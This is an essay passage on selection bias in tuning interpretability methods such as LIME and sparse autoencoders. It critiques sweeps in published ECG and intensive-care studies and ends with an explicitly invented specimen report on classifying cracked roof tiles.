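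| Segments | Photographs used to choose | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The 100-segment setting scores highest, at 0.74, because it happens to suit the first set of photographs. On new photographs it scores 0.70, like the other settings. A paper that reported 0.74 would overstate the tool's faithfulness by 0.04, an error called selection bias.

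The bias grows with the number of settings compared. If $n$ settings are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true one by $c_n\sigma$ on average, where $c_n$ is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the bias is about 0.02 for five settings and 0.05 for 100. If one setting is much better than the others, the bias nearly disappears, because noise rarely changes which setting scores highest.

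The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of data and report results on another. For tools that involve training, this removes only part of the luck. A dictionary may score best in a sweep because its random starting weights happened to work well, and it will keep that advantage on new data. That's fine if the claim is only about that dictionary, but showing that dictionaries of that size are better requires new seeds as well as new data.

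Researchers in language processing had the same problem when they tuned models. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of settings tried. If a share $P(v)$ of the tries scored $v$ or less, the best of $n$ random tries is at most $v$ with probability $P(v)^n$, which determines the expected best score. For four tries with scores of 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.72, the expected best is 0.66 with one try, 0.685 with two and 0.705 with four. In one of the paper's comparisons, logistic regression had the higher expected score when each method got up to ten tries, and a neural network did better with more tries, which the best scores alone would not have shown.

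The same reasoning applies when the inventors of an explanation tool tune it carefully and run its rivals at their defaults. If the tuned method gets eleven tries and an equally good rival gets two, the tuned method's best score will be higher by about one standard deviation of the noise on average.

### A published choice: CADENCE

In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They tried dictionaries of 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents, each with 32, 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. They judged all 16 combinations on the variance explained, the share of dead latents, and the number of latents that respond selectively to a single clinical finding, such as an irregular rhythm. They chose 8,192 latents with 128 active.

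Variance explained was little help in choosing the dictionary size. With 128 active latents, it rose only from 0.966 for the smallest dictionary to 0.969 for the largest. The table below shows the other two criteria, also with 128 active latents. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Dictionary size | Clinically specific latents | Dead latents | Live latents | Specific per 100 live |
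|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 459 | 21% | 6,480 | 7.1 |
| 16,384 | 458 | 49% | 8,360 | 5.5 |
| 32,768 | 440 | 70% | 9,830 | 4.5 |

The paper notes that 459 is the highest count in the grid, but it is only one latent higher than the next. The paper reports no repeated seeds for the grid, so the noise is unknown. If each latent became specific independently of the others, a count near 459 would vary by about 21 from run to run, and even the drop to 440 would be unremarkable. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer 8,192 to 16,384.

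The choice therefore depends on the share of dead latents, but that share can't settle it alone either, because it grows with dictionary size and so would always favour the smallest dictionary. The count has to rule out 4,096, and the dead share then rules out the larger sizes.

Dead latents also affect efficiency more than quality, because they waste memory and computation but never appear in an explanation. The larger dictionaries had about 1,900 and 3,300 more live latents than the chosen one. Duan and colleagues write that most of a larger dictionary is wasted, which is true of its capacity, but something activates those extra live latents. They may respond to details of the heartbeat that have no diagnostic label, and Duan and colleagues present the discovery of such unlabelled patterns as an advantage of SAEs. Counting only latents for labelled findings leaves these out. A dictionary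 size of 8,192 is therefore a sensible and efficient choice for auditing known diagnoses, but the grid doesn't show whether it is a good choice for finding unknown patterns.

The share of dead latents also depends on the amount of training data. When Duan and colleagues retrained the chosen dictionary on about ten times as much data, the share rose from 21% to 33%, while the variance explained hardly changed. They conclude that neither more data nor a larger dictionary improves the result. But they added data only at 8,192 latents. Like any sweep that changes one setting at a time, theirs did not test a larger dictionary and more data together.

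The paper's scoring of individual latents has a smaller selection problem. For each finding, the paper uses the test recordings to pick the latent that detects the finding best, then reports that latent's AUROC on the same recordings. The confidence intervals are calculated as if that latent had been chosen in advance, so they don't account for the role of chance in the selection. The paper also compares the best of 8,192 latents with the best of only 768 numbers in the original activation.

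We can estimate how much this matters for ST depression, the rarest finding in the comparison, which appears in about 1.3% of the recordings. With some 15,000 test recordings, a useless detector's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.021. The best of 8,192 independent useless detectors would reach about 0.58, and the best of 768 about 0.57. The actual scores were 0.82 for the best latent and 0.79 for the best original number, so luck explains very little here. Choosing each latent on half of the recordings and scoring it on the other half would have made this estimate unnecessary.

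### When the metrics favour different sizes

In their study of intensive-care models, Yeo and colleagues varied the dictionary size for a model that predicts death in hospital. Each latent covers a few measurements, such as creatinine and urine output, and up to four time windows within a 48-hour stay. Their faithfulness score is the average change in the prediction when they replace the top-ranked measurements. Their plausibility score is an AUROC for whether the top-ranked measurements are those a standard severity scale counts as abnormal.

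| Latents | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Latents never selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.137 | 0.711 | 0.3% |
| 640 | 0.165 | 0.734 | 0.0% |
| 1,280 | 0.149 | 0.756 | 2.0% |
| 2,560 | 0.143 | 0.700 | 23.5% |

Faithfulness is better with 640 latents and plausibility with 1,280. The larger size was chosen because both scores were competitive there. Unlike in CADENCE, the number of unused latents can't help decide between the two sizes, because both dictionaries use nearly all their latents.

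The case for 1,280 latents is weaker after accounting for variation between seeds. Each row in the table is one training run. In a separate experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained the chosen configuration with three seeds, and its plausibility averaged 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.013. If the run in the table is one of those three, the other two averaged about 0.73, slightly below the single run with 640 latents. The lead in plausibility may well be luck. The chosen configuration's faithfulness averaged 0.140 over the three seeds, which makes the smaller dictionary's 0.165 look even better, although that is also a single run and the best of four.

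They ran two more sweeps, over the number of time windows per latent and the number of windows the SAE may use for each patient. All three sweeps include the same run at the chosen configuration. If that run scored well by chance, all three will peak at the chosen setting, and the peaks won't be independent evidence for it. The third sweep shows signs of this. The paper describes plausibility as rising steadily with the number of windows per patient, but the values are 0.713, 0.716, 0.756, 0.714 and 0.763, and the 0.756 comes from the shared run.

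Any of the 11 configurations in the three sweeps would have supported the paper's main claim that the new method beats its rivals on this task. The least faithful configuration scored 0.128 for faithfulness, compared with 0.100 for the best rival method, and the least plausible scored 0.700 for plausibility, compared with 0.62. The result does depend on the test, because Integrated Gradients scored slightly better on average for the same type of model when typical values were used as replacements. The chosen SAE kept its plausibility of 0.756 on later patients from a separate dataset, so luck in the original sample of patients explains little of the score. The evidence does not support the narrower claim that 1,280 is the best size.

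### What to report, and why

Barez and colleagues say standards in mechanistic interpretability are still evolving. In *Make mechanistic interpretability auditable*, which Mahale cites, Lan and colleagues (2026) call for auditing standards and describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that each was partly correct and that the two weren't comparable. Better reporting might have shown readers sooner why the first two papers disagreed, though it wouldn't have made them agree.

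Dodge and colleagues' checklist for tuned models also works well for explanation tools. Researchers who follow it report the range of every hyperparameter, the number of settings they tried, how they picked those settings, the criterion for choosing among them, and the computing hardware and running time. Explanation tools need a few more items, because they produce both a score and an account that people will read.

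The report should start by listing every setting and the values tried, including those the analyst abandoned early. Readers need the number of tries to estimate the selection bias. They also need the range of values, because a tool can appear stable just because the analyst tried a narrow range, as the unlearning results for GPT-2 Large showed.

Each range needs a reason, because an analyst who can choose any range can choose one that gives the conclusion they want. Mahale's method for turning circuits into statements uses cut-offs to call a circuit small or large, and a sceptic could suspect he chose them to produce a high flip rate. He therefore recalculated the flip rate, originally 73%, with nine other sets of cut-offs and got rates between 70% and 77%. He also logged every change to his registered plan, recording the date and whether he had already seen the affected result.

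The report should next state how many seeds were run, at which settings, and what the seeds control. The single runs at 640 and 1,280 latents show the problem with using only one seed per setting.

A report should count discarded runs separately for each level of each setting. Over half of Mahale's specifications produced no circuit, and the losses were very uneven:

| Measure of success | Specifications discarded |
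|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Lead of the right answer | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness was meant to account for a quarter of the specifications but made up 52% of those that remained. A reader who saw only the total would think the pooled results weighted the four measures equally.

The same goes for parts of an explanation that the analyst leaves out. In CADENCE, a language model described a sample of latents and then predicted where each would be active, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The sample came from 2,991 latents that had passed several filters and made up fewer than half of the live ones. Duan and colleagues added one of the filters because nearly all the descriptions that failed in a pilot were of latents it would remove. They disclose this, so a careful reader can see that 0.65 describes the easier half of the dictionary.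 The paper overstates its result when it concludes that the method describes and validates every latent.

Plotting a result against the cut-off is better than reporting it at a single value, because readers can then apply their own cut-off. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) compared SAEs from models that outline tumours in brain scans. They counted two latents as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8, a value they chose by a sweep to balance stability and coverage. With that cut-off, the models for adults and children shared 58.9% of their latents, and the models for adult tumours and healthy brains shared 36.1%. These percentages can only fall as the cut-off rises. The first pair might share more than the second at every cut-off, and a plot would show whether it does.

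Readers also need to see some explanations at several settings. The analyst should choose these examples by a stated rule, because otherwise it is tempting to show the best-looking ones. One simple rule is to show the inputs with the lowest, median and highest agreement between two settings, which guarantees that the worst case appears.

A paper should then separate the conclusions that hold at every defensible setting from those that don't. Otherwise, readers tend to trust everything in it or nothing. The intensive-care study would lose little by reporting that its method beat the rivals at all 11 configurations and that the best dictionary size remains uncertain.

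The report should state the compute used for the whole search, not only the final run. Readers can then see whether rival methods were tuned unequally and judge whether they have the resources to repeat the work.

### The cost of sweeps

However, few people have the compute to do all this. If the compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its dictionary size, a grid like the one in CADENCE takes 30 times as much as training only the chosen dictionary, or 90 times with three seeds for every cell. For a large language model, training even one extra dictionary may be impractical.

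Designs that need less compute answer part of the objection. Some settings apply only after the step that takes the most compute, so one run of that step can be reused for many specifications. Mahale needed 1,320 circuit-discovery runs for 15,840 specifications, because each run could be combined with four measures of success and three thresholds. Matryoshka SAEs give several dictionary sizes from one training run, and public collections of SAEs let many organisations use a sweep that one of them has run.

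A staged sweep also saves a lot of compute. With the same 16 combinations, the analyst could train all four sizes at one sparsity level, then the best size at the other three sparsity levels, and finally two extra seeds for each of the two leading sizes. If those sizes are 8,192 and 16,384, the total is about 17 times the compute needed to train the chosen dictionary, instead of 90 times. However, a staged sweep can miss interactions between size and sparsity.

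Trying dictionaries from small to large and stopping when the score levels off can fail badly, although it looks even more attractive because the largest dictionaries account for more than half of the grid's compute. Selectivity in GPT-2 Large hardly changed between 4,000 and 8,000 latents, so an analyst following this rule would have stopped there and missed the jump at 16,000.

The rest of the objection is serious for the largest models. Researchers with a small budget should make smaller claims. To claim that a dictionary has a latent that responds to sarcasm, they only need to test that latent, without a sweep. They would need a sweep to claim that the model represents sarcasm as a single feature, because a dictionary of another width might split the latent in two.

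### A specimen report

Everything in this example is invented. A factory uses a classifier to flag cracked roof tiles in photographs, and inspectors use LIME maps to decide where to look. The score is the share of tiles for which the top-ranked segments, always covering 12% of the photograph, include the widest point of the crack. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

| Segments | Grey fill | Blurred fill |
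|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settings and ranges | 25, 50, 100 and 200 segments; grey or blurred fill; all eight combinations |
| Reasons for the ranges | With fewer than 25 segments, one segment can cover a third of a tile's width; with more than 200, most are narrower than a crack. Both fills are common in published work. |
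| Fixed settings | 2,000 altered copies per map. Doubling this on 20 tiles raised the score by 0.05 at 200 segments and by less than 0.01 elsewhere, so part of the drop at 200 is sampling error. |
| Seeds | Five per combination; the seed controls which segments LIME hides |
| Discarded runs | 2 of 40, both with 200 segments and blurred fill, which ran out of memory. That cell rests on three seeds. |
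| Rule for choosing, written before the first run | The fewest segments within 0.03 of the best score; if both fills qualify, the one that scores higher |
| Choice | 50 segments, grey fill |
| Score on 200 new tiles | 0.70, compared with 0.72 on the 200 tiles used to choose. An edge detector scores 0.48 and random segments 0.12. |
| Example maps | The tiles with the lowest, median and highest agreement between 50 and 100 segments, each shown at all four numbers of segments |
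| Conclusion that survives | The crack outranks the printed serial number on 79% to 91% of tiles, depending on the combination. |
| Conclusion that does not | Which end of the crack matters more. The answer changes for 34% of tiles between 50 and 100 segments. |
| Compute | About 5 GPU hours, of which the final scoring on new tiles took half an hour |
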